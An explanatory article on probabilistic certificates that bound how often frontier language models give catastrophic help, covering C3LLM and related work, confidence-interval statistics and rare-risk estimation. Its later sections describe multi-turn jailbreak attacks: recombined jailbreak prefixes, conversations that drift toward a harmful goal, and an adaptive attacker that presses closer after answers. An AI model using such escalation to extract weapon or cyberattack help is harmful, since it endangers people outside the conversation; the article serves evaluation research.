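# Probabilistic certificates of catastrophic risk in frontier language models: their use before release, for the public and for comparing models

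## The proposal and the terms it uses

A probabilistic certificate for a language model gives a range for how often the model fails, such as "between 5% and 20% of the time", with a confidence level (usually 95%) and an exact description of the inputs the range covers. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon, proposed such certificates for grave failures, meaning replies that would help someone build explosives, synthesize a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Their framework, C3LLM, certifies whole conversations rather than single questions.

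A developer about to release a model and a member of the public about to use it might both want to know how likely the model is to help someone do great harm. They usually get a test report giving the number of attack prompts tried and the number that worked. The developer can at least see which prompts need a fix, but neither reader can tell from the report how the model would do on prompts that nobody tried.

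### Terms

A large language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. In a multi-turn conversation, the user and the model exchange messages, and the model receives the whole exchange so far with each new message, so each reply depends on the earlier ones. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) point out in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* that an attacker may need several turns to build up a context, push a boundary gradually, or use the model's own earlier replies against it.

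Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model: filters on incoming messages and outgoing replies, monitoring, and account controls. A jailbreak is a wording meant to get past these safeguards. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), most safeguards judge one exchange at a time, so a filter can approve every message in a conversation that has become unsafe as a whole.

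Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out which attacks work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The attack success rate is the number of attacks that worked divided by the number tried, and the judge is the person or model that decides from each reply whether the attack worked.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model. Many writers loosely call such models open-source. A closed model stays on its provider's machines, and outsiders reach it only through the provider's service. Testers with white-box access can inspect a model's weights and internal computations, while those with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.

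### The case against a fixed list of attacks

Wang and colleagues criticize attack success rates on benchmarks because the rates depend on which attacks the compilers included and carry no statistical guarantee about any others. In their example, a benchmark of 20 attack conversations, each five messages long, can expose at most 20 dangerous conversations, but its 100 messages can form 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, sequences of the same length. They argue that every model will fail on some sequence in a space that large, so how often a randomly drawn conversation turns dangerous might separate a better model from a worse one, while the mere existence of a dangerous conversation does not.

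The second complaint needs some qualification, because anyone can compute a confidence interval around a benchmark score. But that interval doesn't describe any larger pool of prompts, since the benchmark's compilers picked the prompts by hand instead of drawing them at random from one. A certificate defines the pool that its interval describes.

The meaning of a certified interval also depends on how sequences are drawn. Wang and colleagues infer from an interval of 40% to 60% that at least 40% of the possible sequences can lead to a dangerous answer. This follows in their example because every sequence is equally likely. If some sequences are likelier than others, the 40% is a share of the total probability, and a few common sequences could account for most of it.

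### Two meanings of "certify"

Certifying a model, in the statistical sense, means computing a bound from samples. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a tester draws inputs independently from a stated distribution, counts how often the model behaves as it should, and uses the counts to compute an interval for the true rate at a chosen confidence level. If a tester draws 50 conversations and finds no dangerous reply in any of them, the certificate at 95% confidence puts the share of conversations with a dangerous reply between 0 and about 7%. The specification consists of the distribution of conversations and the rule for what counts as failure, and the interval can't be interpreted without it.

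To certify something, in the everyday sense, is to vouch for it. For example, a laboratory tests a kettle against a published safety standard, attests that the kettle meets it, and allows the manufacturer to print a mark on the base. In a certification scheme like this one, someone decides in advance what is good enough, and a named body is responsible for the verdict.

A model does not have to pass a test to be certified in the statistical sense. A model that gave dangerous replies in most of the 50 conversations would get a certificate as valid as the one above. Wang and colleagues certify that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, fails more than 70% of the time in one set of cybercrime tests. A shopper who read that the model was "certified by researchers at Illinois and Amazon" would not expect that failure rate.

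The wording that researchers and their universities use makes it easy to mistake a certificate for a guarantee of safety. *Keeping chatbots free of biases* (Adams, 2024), a news item from the Illinois computing school, introduces an earlier framework by the same group "for certifying bias in the output of LLMs" and ends on the impact of "guaranteeing the reliability, safety, and trustworthiness of chatbots". Despite the headline, the framework measures bias rather than preventing it, and it guarantees none of those three qualities. Its guarantee applies only to the interval it reports. If testers repeated the sampling many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate, however bad that rate was.

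### Where these certificates come from

Machine-learning researchers were already using the word "certificate" in a stricter and narrower sense. They tried to prove that no input change below a fixed size, such as a slight alteration of the pixels in a picture, could flip a model's classification. Others extended the idea to text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that protect a single prompt, including randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, and erase-and-check, which deletes pieces of the prompt and tests what remains.

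Liu and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to conversations, where it weakens with each turn. If the worst-case probability of staying safe is 0.95 in each turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only 0.60 over ten turns and 0.08 over fifty. They recover some of the loss by sorting the possible states of a conversation into clusters and separately bounding the risk of staying inside a cluster and the risk of moving to another. In a worked example with 20 turns and 0.9 per turn, this raises the guaranteed probability from 0.12 to 0.24. The bound holds against any attacker who makes only small edits to given messages, up to five characters in the experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not cover someone who rephrases a request or leads up to it over several turns.

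*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses "certificate" in another technical sense, for a bound on how far an attacker can push a model built for one job, such as customer support, into producing text on other subjects.

The Illinois group, led by Gagandeep Singh, switched from bounding the worst case to bounding an average, partly because this can be done by sampling a model's replies, without access to its weights. White-box proof methods require weights, which the providers of closed models do not share, and do not scale to models of this size, Chaudhary and colleagues write in *Lumos*. *QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, February 2024) first applied the sampling approach to knowledge comprehension. Their 2026 version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, draws its questions at random from networks of linked facts,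 some of them medical, and mixes in distracting text.

Certificates for bias followed in May 2024, in work published the next year as *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts a random prefix before each prompt in a set whose prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention, and bounds the probability that a model answers the whole set without bias. Some prefixes were strings of random tokens, and others were recombinations of known jailbreaks.

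Their results only partly support the argument against fixed lists. On prompts about gender and professions, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time with no prefix and 99.9% with one unaltered jailbreak. With the recombined jailbreaks, the bounds averaged 80% and 96%, so the fixed test had made the model look better than it was. But on prompts about racial stereotypes, recombining the jailbreak weakened the attack on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. It gave unbiased answers 72.9% of the time with the unaltered jailbreak, while the bounds averaged 85% and 99% with the recombined ones. Prompts drawn at random from a large pool can be weaker attacks than a single well-chosen prompt, and a certificate reflects only the prompts drawn.

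In 2025, C3LLM moved from single prompts to conversations, counting a conversation as failed if at least one reply gives away the dangerous information. Later that year, *Lumos* supplied a programming language in which testers can write all of these specifications. It also makes the strongest claims for the approach: that sampling gives "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments" and that major companies have already adopted it. Whether the first claim holds depends on what one wants guaranteed, since Liu and colleagues report worst-case bounds, though of a narrow kind, for two closed models that they accessed only through the providers' services. For the second claim, *Lumos* cites a report from only one company, Amazon, which co-wrote and funded C3LLM.

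### Three claims and five premises

In its ethics statement, the C3LLM paper says that developers can use its certificates to evaluate and compare models systematically before deployment, and that the certificates can inform the public of the potential harms of interacting with language models. It adds that the method applies "equally" to open and closed models because it needs only black-box access. The bias paper's ethics statement is almost the same, but it says the method could be applied to "even closed-source" models, which is a weaker claim.

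Wang and colleagues test models. They do not follow a developer through a release decision or put a certificate in front of a lay reader, so all three claims are still proposals. To get from a valid interval to a useful one, each of them needs some version of these premises:

1. The sampled conversations matter: they resemble what real attackers or users would do, or are at least a fair stand-in for it.
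2. The labels are right: the judge marks as dangerous the replies that are dangerous, and no others.
3. The bound is tight enough to bear on the decision at hand.
4. The thing tested is the thing released, with the same weights and the same safeguards around them.
5. The reader can act on the result.

A formula from Burden and colleagues shows how much hangs on the first two. They write the overall risk of a model *M* as

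$$\operatorname{Risk}(M)=\sum_{U,C,o} P(U)\,P(C\mid U,M)\,P(o\mid C,U,M)\,\operatorname{Harm}(o)$$

which multiplies the probability of each kind of user *U*, the probability that this user has conversation *C* with the model, the probability of output *o* in that conversation, and the harm that *o* does, and then adds everything up. A certificate measures the third factor. In place of the first two the tester puts a distribution of their own making, and in place of the last, the judge's yes or no. The 95% confidence covers the luck of the draw and neither of these substitutions. They can be rough: in the bias paper, the automatic detector for one of the two datasets agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases.

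The developer's claim looks much stronger for finding faults in a model than for clearing it. A developer who concludes that a model is safe enough to release relies on the upper bound and needs all five premises. Premise 3 is already doubtful at the usual sample size, because 50 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of one in fourteen. Concluding that a model is not ready requires much less. A high lower bound means that the tester has transcripts of dangerous replies, and if the labels are right and the model is the one due for release, it hardly matters that the conversations were contrived.

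The bias paper's appendix for practitioners lets developers choose their own confidence level, number of samples, detector and prompt distribution. That suits a company testing its own product, but if two companies each choose their own settings, their certificates can't be compared.

For the public, premise 5 is the doubtful one. A lay reader cannot check the tester's choices and may well take "certified" in the sense it has for a kettle. There is another difficulty, which may come from applying a sentence about bias to catastrophe. Someone who reads a stereotype in a chatbot's reply is harmed by their own conversation and could avoid this by switching chatbots. Weapon instructions endanger people outside the conversation, whose own choice of chatbot does not protect them. To help them, a certificate probably has to reach someone who can withhold or change the model.

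The claim about open and closed models rests on the fact that a tester can send prompts to either. However, one of the three kinds of prefix in the bias paper adds noise to a model's internal representation of the text, and Chaudhary and colleagues could use it only on open models. Premise 4 is the larger worry. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Google's Gemini with its safety filters switched off, to examine the model's own training. Wang and colleagues attribute the low failure rates of Amazon's Nova Premier largely to its built-in guardrails. The same black-box test can therefore yield a figure for a model, as with Gemini, or for a service, as with Nova Premier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it after the test, and the certificate will then no longer describe the model that person is running.

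## What a probabilistic certificate says and how small a risk it can bound

The tester calculates the interval in a certificate from the number of failed conversations, using a formula from 1934. The same formula determines how many conversations the tester has to run, which is a very large number for rare harms.

### From a count to an interval

Wang and colleagues fix the number of conversations at 50 per certificate. They draw each one by the same random procedure, regardless of how the earlier ones went, and count how many the judge labels as failures.

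Let *p* be the unknown probability that such a conversation fails. Because the draws are independent, the number of failures *X* in *n* conversations behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. It has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$$

The tester has to work back from the known *X* to the unknown *p*. The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson did this by ruling out every value of *p* that would make the observed count too surprising. A value is too high if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of the observed count or lower, and too low if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of the observed count or higher. The remaining values form the 95% interval.

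Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the equations for the lower end *p*<sub>L</sub> and the upper end *p*<sub>U</sub> after *x* failures, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

With no failures, the lower end is zero and only one term of the right-hand sum remains. For 50 conversations, the equation is then (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>50</sup> = 0.025, so *p*<sub>U</sub> = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/50</sup>, or 7.1%. With one failure, the lower end solves 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>50</sup> = 0.025, so *p*<sub>L</sub> is 0.05%. For most other counts, a computer has to solve the equations.

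| Failures in 50 conversations | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| 25 | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| 43 | 73.3% | 94.2% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues round to three decimal places, so for one failure they print a lower bound of 0.001, or 0.1%, about twice the exact value. They certify each scenario (one dangerous goal, with its own pool of 100 questions) separately and publish the median lower bound and the median upper bound across scenarios. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios, those medians are 0.1% and 10.6%, which correspond to one failure in 50. The upper bound may be higher than 10.6% in up to half of the scenarios.

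### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing *p* if it were repeated many times. Any particular interval either contains *p* or doesn't. Chaudhary and colleagues write in *Lumos* that the interval contains the true probability with probability 95%, which is correct before the sample is drawn but is easily misread afterwards as a claim about the finished interval. To attach a probability to a finished interval, a reader would also need a view on which failure rates were plausible before the test. Someone who knows that a model went through extensive safety training might reasonably doubt a failure rate of 6%, even though 50 clean conversations don't exclude it.

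The 95% also doesn't mean that 95% of conversations are safe, or that the test reached 95% of the dangerous ones.

Wang and colleagues repeated one of their certificates ten times, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and describe the variation between runs as low. The median lower and upper bounds were 46% and 75%, which correspond to 30 or 31 failures in 50. With a failure rate near 61%, the observed rate should vary between runs by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the interval is wide enough to allow for this. Repetition can't reveal an error that all ten runs share, such as a judge that is always too lenient.

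The 95% confidence level also applies to each certificate separately. The main evaluation covers 68 scenarios and four ways of drawing conversations, so each model gets 272 certificates. Even if everything works as it should, up to 13 or 14 of them can be expected to miss the true rate. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that all 272 were right could divide the 5% chance of error among them, but then 50 clean conversations would give an upper bound of 17% instead of 7.1%. The distinction between separate and joint confidence matters most to a reader who picks the best or worst result from a long table, because extreme results are more likely to be partly due to luck.

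### Certificates of danger and certificates of safety

Every interval for a model's failure rate has a lower and an upper bound, but usually only one of them is useful. A high lower bound is a certificate of danger, since it means the model fails at least that often, while a low upper bound is a certificate of safety, since it means the model fails at most that often.

If a tester runs ten conversations and all ten fail, the lower bound on the failure rate is 69%. If none fail, the upper bound is 31%. The bounds are symmetric, but almost anyone would call a failure rate of 69% unacceptable, and almost nobody would release a model knowing only that it helps with weapons less than 31% of the time. A small sample can easily detect the failure rates at which people call a model dangerous, but it can't establish the far lower rates they require before calling it safe.

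The same thing happens near a threshold of 1%. Three failures in 50 conversations are enough to certify a failure rate above 1%, because the interval's lower bound is then 1.25%. Certifying a rate below 1% with the same kind of interval takes about 370 conversations with no failures.

The Illinois group's most striking results are all certificates of danger. Wang and colleagues' lower bound of more than 70% for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in a sample of 50. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues certify that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gives unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also find that Qwen-3 4B, a small text model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. A sample of 50 is large enough for findings like these.

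A probabilistic certificate is of little use for rare dangers, even when it is meant to show that a model is dangerous, because its lower bound on the risk stays at zero until a test produces a failure. Nazeri and colleagues show this with a single prompt at two temperatures (the temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words). They saw no harmful replies at 0.7, where the lower bound was zero, and four at 1.0, where the bounds jumped after each one.

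### The rule of three

How many clean conversations does a certificate of safety need? Here the tester cares only about the upper bound and can spend the whole 5% on that side. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. So

$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

With no failures in *n* tries, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 50 conversations, the rule gives 6%, close to the exact one-sided figure of 5.8%.

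| Upper bound to certify | Clean conversations, one-sided | Clean conversations, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 3.7 million |

At five messages per conversation, the last row requires at least 15 million replies, each of which a person or an automated system has to judge. All the figures also assume that no conversation fails. With one failure, the one-sided bound of 1% needs about 470 conversations instead of 300. The tester must also fix the number of conversations in advance. Someone who keeps adding conversations until the bound looks good enough no longer has 95% confidence in it, because they have had many chances to stop when the results were good by luck.

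Wang and colleagues justify a sample size of 50 by varying it from 10 to 100 on one Llama scenario, where the bounds stabilize at around 50. This is reasonable for a model that fails about half the time, whose interval narrows only from 29 percentage points to 20 when the sample doubles from 50 to 100. But 50 is too small for the models that someone might want to certify as safe. If a model never fails, the same doubling cuts the upper bound from 7.1% to 3.6%, and each further doubling halves it again.

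Wang and colleagues ran 13,600 conversations per model, 50 for each of 272 certificates. If a model had failed in none of them, a tester could have pooled them into a one-sided upper bound of about 1 in 4,500 on its average failure rate. No model came close to zero failures. Amazon's Nova Premier, one of the two safest, had a median of two failures in 50 on chemical and biological scenarios under two of the four ways of drawing conversations. A low average over the 68 scenarios could also hide one in which the model fails often.

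A statistical model can sometimes extract more information from a limited sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the variation between test questions from a language model's inconsistency on the same question. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, evaluators often don't make clear whether a score refers to the fixed questions in a benchmark or to the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are broader because they also account for chance in which questions were included. A certificate needs these broader intervals because it always refers to a population.

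Running each question several times narrows these intervals only by averaging out the model's inconsistency, so a tester who ran 50 conversations ten times each could not put *n* = 500 into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The generalized linear mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend narrow the intervals further, but they require assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the language models get many questions right and many wrong. If the data contained no failures, the upper bound would probably depend mostly on the assumptions.

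### From one conversation to many

A certificate bounds the risk of one conversation, but an attacker can start another. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *m* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

since the only alternative is that all *m* fail. At 7.1%, the upper bound after 50 clean conversations, someone who tries 20 times has a 77% chance of success. So a perfect score on the usual test doesn't exclude a model that most attackers could defeat in an afternoon.

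The uncertainty also grows with repeated tries. One failure in 50, the median result for Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios, gives a range of 0.05% to 10.6% for one conversation. Over 20 tries, the range becomes 1% to 89%.

Across a whole user base, the expected number of failures is often easier to work with. It is the number of conversations multiplied by *p*. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, a million conversations produce ten failures on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. These figures apply only if the conversations are like those in the test, and most users never ask for anything dangerous.

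Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. This gives one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none. A footnote in the paper treats the expected number and this probability as roughly equal, but the approximation works only when the expected number is well below one.

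To certify a whole deployment, a developer would have to run far more test conversations than attackers will ever run in use. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the next million attack conversations have less than a 5% chance of producing even one failure. By the formula, the risk per conversation must be below about 1 in 20 million. By the rule of three, certifying this takes 58 million test conversations without a failure. The ratio of 58 to 1 stays about the same for any large deployment at the same confidence and risk levels.

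### Where independence fails

The calculation for the expected number holds even if conversations influence one another, as long as each has the same average risk. The formula for repeated tries assumes that conversations are independent. That assumption is fairly safe inside the test, where the tester controls the draws, but much less safe outside it.

Some conversations are far more likely than others to make the model fail. Suppose one in 14 always does and the rest never do. The failure rate is then about 7.1%, and an attacker who draws 20 new conversations succeeds 77% of the time, as before. But an attacker who repeats a single conversation 20 times has the same chance of success as one who tries it once.

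Real models fall in between. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. They first took one reply to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random replies to each. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. If every request to Olmo-3-7B had carried the same 0.3% risk per try, nearly all would have produced a harmful reply within 10,000 tries, but more than four in five produced none. This comparison is rough because the single replies and the repeated ones used different settings. Repeated requests are a real danger, but the simple formula can greatly overstate how much they raise the risk.

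Attackers who learn from failed attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts. One of Wang and colleagues' methods for sampling conversations adapts to refusals within a conversation but starts the next one afresh, whereas a person would remember what almost worked. Somebody who finds a conversation that succeeds can also share it, and the model's failures then come in clusters. A provider can reduce an attacker's chance of success by closing the account after a few suspicious attempts, before the twentieth try.

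### Estimating risks that sampling cannot reach

To avoid running millions of conversations for every model, several groups have looked for shortcuts. Their methods all use more information about each reply than a yes or no, and most depend on the model's inner workings or on the probabilities it assigns to words.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query which fails to draw out a dangerous answer still has some probability of doing so. They call this its elicitation probability. Two queries that both met with refusals might have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and an ordinary test would record them as the same. If the *i*-th query has elicitation probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one dangerous answer across *n* queries is

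$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which extends the formula for repeated tries to queries with unequal risks.

The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries, because they often carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries and convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for large ψ

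$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores. They then extend it to where *S* equals one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a deployment of 10,000 or 100,000 queries.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small subsets with the results from larger ones. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes far less computing than sampling replies. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures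 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, though many of the probabilities were tiny. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

A developer could use such a forecast as a warning, but not as the upper bound of a certificate, because nothing guarantees that the straight line continues. A model might refuse every ordinary query and comply only after one rare phrase, and a line through ten scores from ordinary queries would not show this. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for them. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they checked the method only up to deployments a thousand times larger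 than the test.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models, with one, two and four layers (frontier models have far more). They estimated how often a given token, a word or piece of a word, would be the model's top choice on random input. The true probabilities, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once in plain sampling.

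Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and corrects for this afterwards. If an input is a thousand times likelier under the altered distribution than under the original, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is right on average, but the tester has to find some inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail, which doesn't require any triggering input. One such method splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. It works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and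 the "behavior" was a single token, a much simpler setting than a conversation about weapons.

In a follow-up on the same models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) find that importance sampling often estimates the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, because the search never finds a triggering input. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The method that recombines activations avoids zeros but overestimates the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

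Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive one-in-ten steps. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more from token to token. The new method usually does better when underestimates and overestimates count about equally, but the method that tends to overestimate does better when underestimates count for much more, as they should for catastrophic risks. That method still doesn't give an upper bound, because it may not overestimate on models other than these small ones.

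Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to models that people use. For each request, they alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered version, and reweight them to estimate the original model's risk. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, for which the rule of three would require 30,000 clean replies. However, if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original can give, a finite sample may miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording is weak evidence of the risk for another.

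Nazeri and colleagues object that none of these approaches guarantees the accuracy of its estimates. Their own method guarantees a lower bound on the risk for a single prompt, if the judge's labels are right. A model builds a reply word by word, so its possible replies form a branching tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of the word probabilities along it. The method searches the tree for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. However poor the search, the total can't exceed the true risk, and it doesn't depend on which replies happen to be sampled. The method can therefore certify a danger too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. It doesn't help much with certifying safety, because any unexplored branch might be harmful, and for replies of ordinary length the unexplored branches account for nearly all of the probability.

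## Which conversations a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the distribution of conversations that the tester sampled from. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 through the same chemical and biological scenarios with several simulated attackers. When the attacker asked questions in random order and sometimes added jailbreak text, the median bounds on the failure rate were 55% and 82%. When the attacker adapted to the model's refusals, they were 21% and 49%. Both results can be correct because DeepSeek-R1's failure rate on weapons questions depends on who is asking and how.

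### How C3LLM builds its conversations

The 68 scenarios in the main evaluation come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and each has one harmful goal. Wang and colleagues considered it unrealistic for an attacker to ask for the goal outright in the middle of a conversation, so they collected related, less harmful questions around it. They had three language models each name ten people or books connected with the goal and write five questions about each one. After removing duplicates, they picked 20 of the people and books at random, which left 100 questions per scenario. Some of these questions, such as what a scientist is known for, are harmless by themselves.

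Two of the three question-writing models, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, were also among the six models under test, and they had the highest failure rates. They may be the least safe of the six. But a model might also answer more readily when a question is written in its own style, and Wang and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two explanations.

The next step is to decide which questions can follow one another. A small language model turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is

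$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 for questions that mean nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues join two questions in a graph if their similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 the questions have too little in common, and above 0.8 they are almost duplicates.

A random process then picks five questions without repeating any. It is a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The state has to include the questions already used as well as the current one so that the process can avoid repeats. Sequences that can't reach a fifth question don't count.

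If any question may follow any other, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 possible sequences, or about nine billion, all equally likely. Sequences that follow the graph are not equally likely. The sampler picks the last question first and works backwards, choosing at random among the unused neighbors each time. If the four steps offer *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, *d*<sub>3</sub> and *d*<sub>4</sub> unused neighbors, the path has a probability proportional to

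$$\frac{1}{d_1 d_2 d_3 d_4}$$

A path with five choices at every step is therefore 10,000 times as likely as one with 50. So a lower bound of 40% on the failure rate of these paths wouldn't mean that at least 40% of them can fail.

### Four kinds of attacker

C3LLM uses four distributions, which one can think of as four users of increasing skill.

The least skilled user asks five of the 100 questions in random order. Each message has a 20% chance of starting with jailbreak text, which the sampler assembles from known jailbreaks, so about 67% of these conversations (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) contain at least one jailbreak. This user could be someone who has copied a trick from the internet and doesn't know the subject.

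A user who stays on topic follows a path in the graph, with each question related to the one before. Wang and colleagues regard these paths as natural conversations. A path can end at any of the 100 questions.

The sampler represents someone who knows where the conversation should end up by drawing the last question only from those with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8 to the harmful goal. Wang and colleagues write that this restriction "consistently" makes the attack more effective than leaving the last question unrestricted. In their table of medians, the restriction raised the bounds for nine of the 12 combinations of model and subject, left two unchanged and lowered one.

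The sampler for the most skilled user favors questions closer to the harmful goal after an answer and questions further away after a refusal, by a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If ten unused neighboring questions are closer and ten are further away, it moves closer after an answer 71% of the time. If five are closer and 15 further away, it moves closer only 45% of the time, so it often moves away from the goal even after an answer. Refusals are also fairly rare, at roughly 15% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4 and roughly 20% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

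Even the adaptive sampler is a crude approximation of a person. It takes into account only whether the model refused, while a person would read the reply and ask about whatever was missing. All 100 questions are fixed before the conversation starts. Some refer to an earlier exchange, but the sampler can place them after something unrelated. When Wang and colleagues sent one such question to Llama on its own, the model replied that there was no story to refer to.

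But the arrangement of the questions matters. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a question in isolation but answered it among other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier replies could also give a vague question a definite subject, and the model then answered with specifics instead of generalities.

### When a conversation counts as failed

Let *D<sub>n</sub>* be one of the four distributions over sequences of *n* questions, with *n* = 5 in the main tests. For a sequence γ drawn from it, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the model's reply to question *i*, and let *J*(*r<sub>i</sub>*) be 1 if the judge decides that the reply gives away the harmful goal and 0 otherwise. The certificate bounds

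$$p=\Pr_{\gamma\sim D_n}\bigl[\,J(r_i)=1\ \text{for at least one } i\in\{0,\dots,n-1\}\,\bigr]$$

or in words, the probability that at least one reply in a random conversation is harmful. If the model's replies vary from run to run, the probability also covers that variation, at whatever settings the tester used.

Under this rule, every additional reply is another chance to fail. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, the failure rate would be 10% for one question, 41% for five and 61% for nine.

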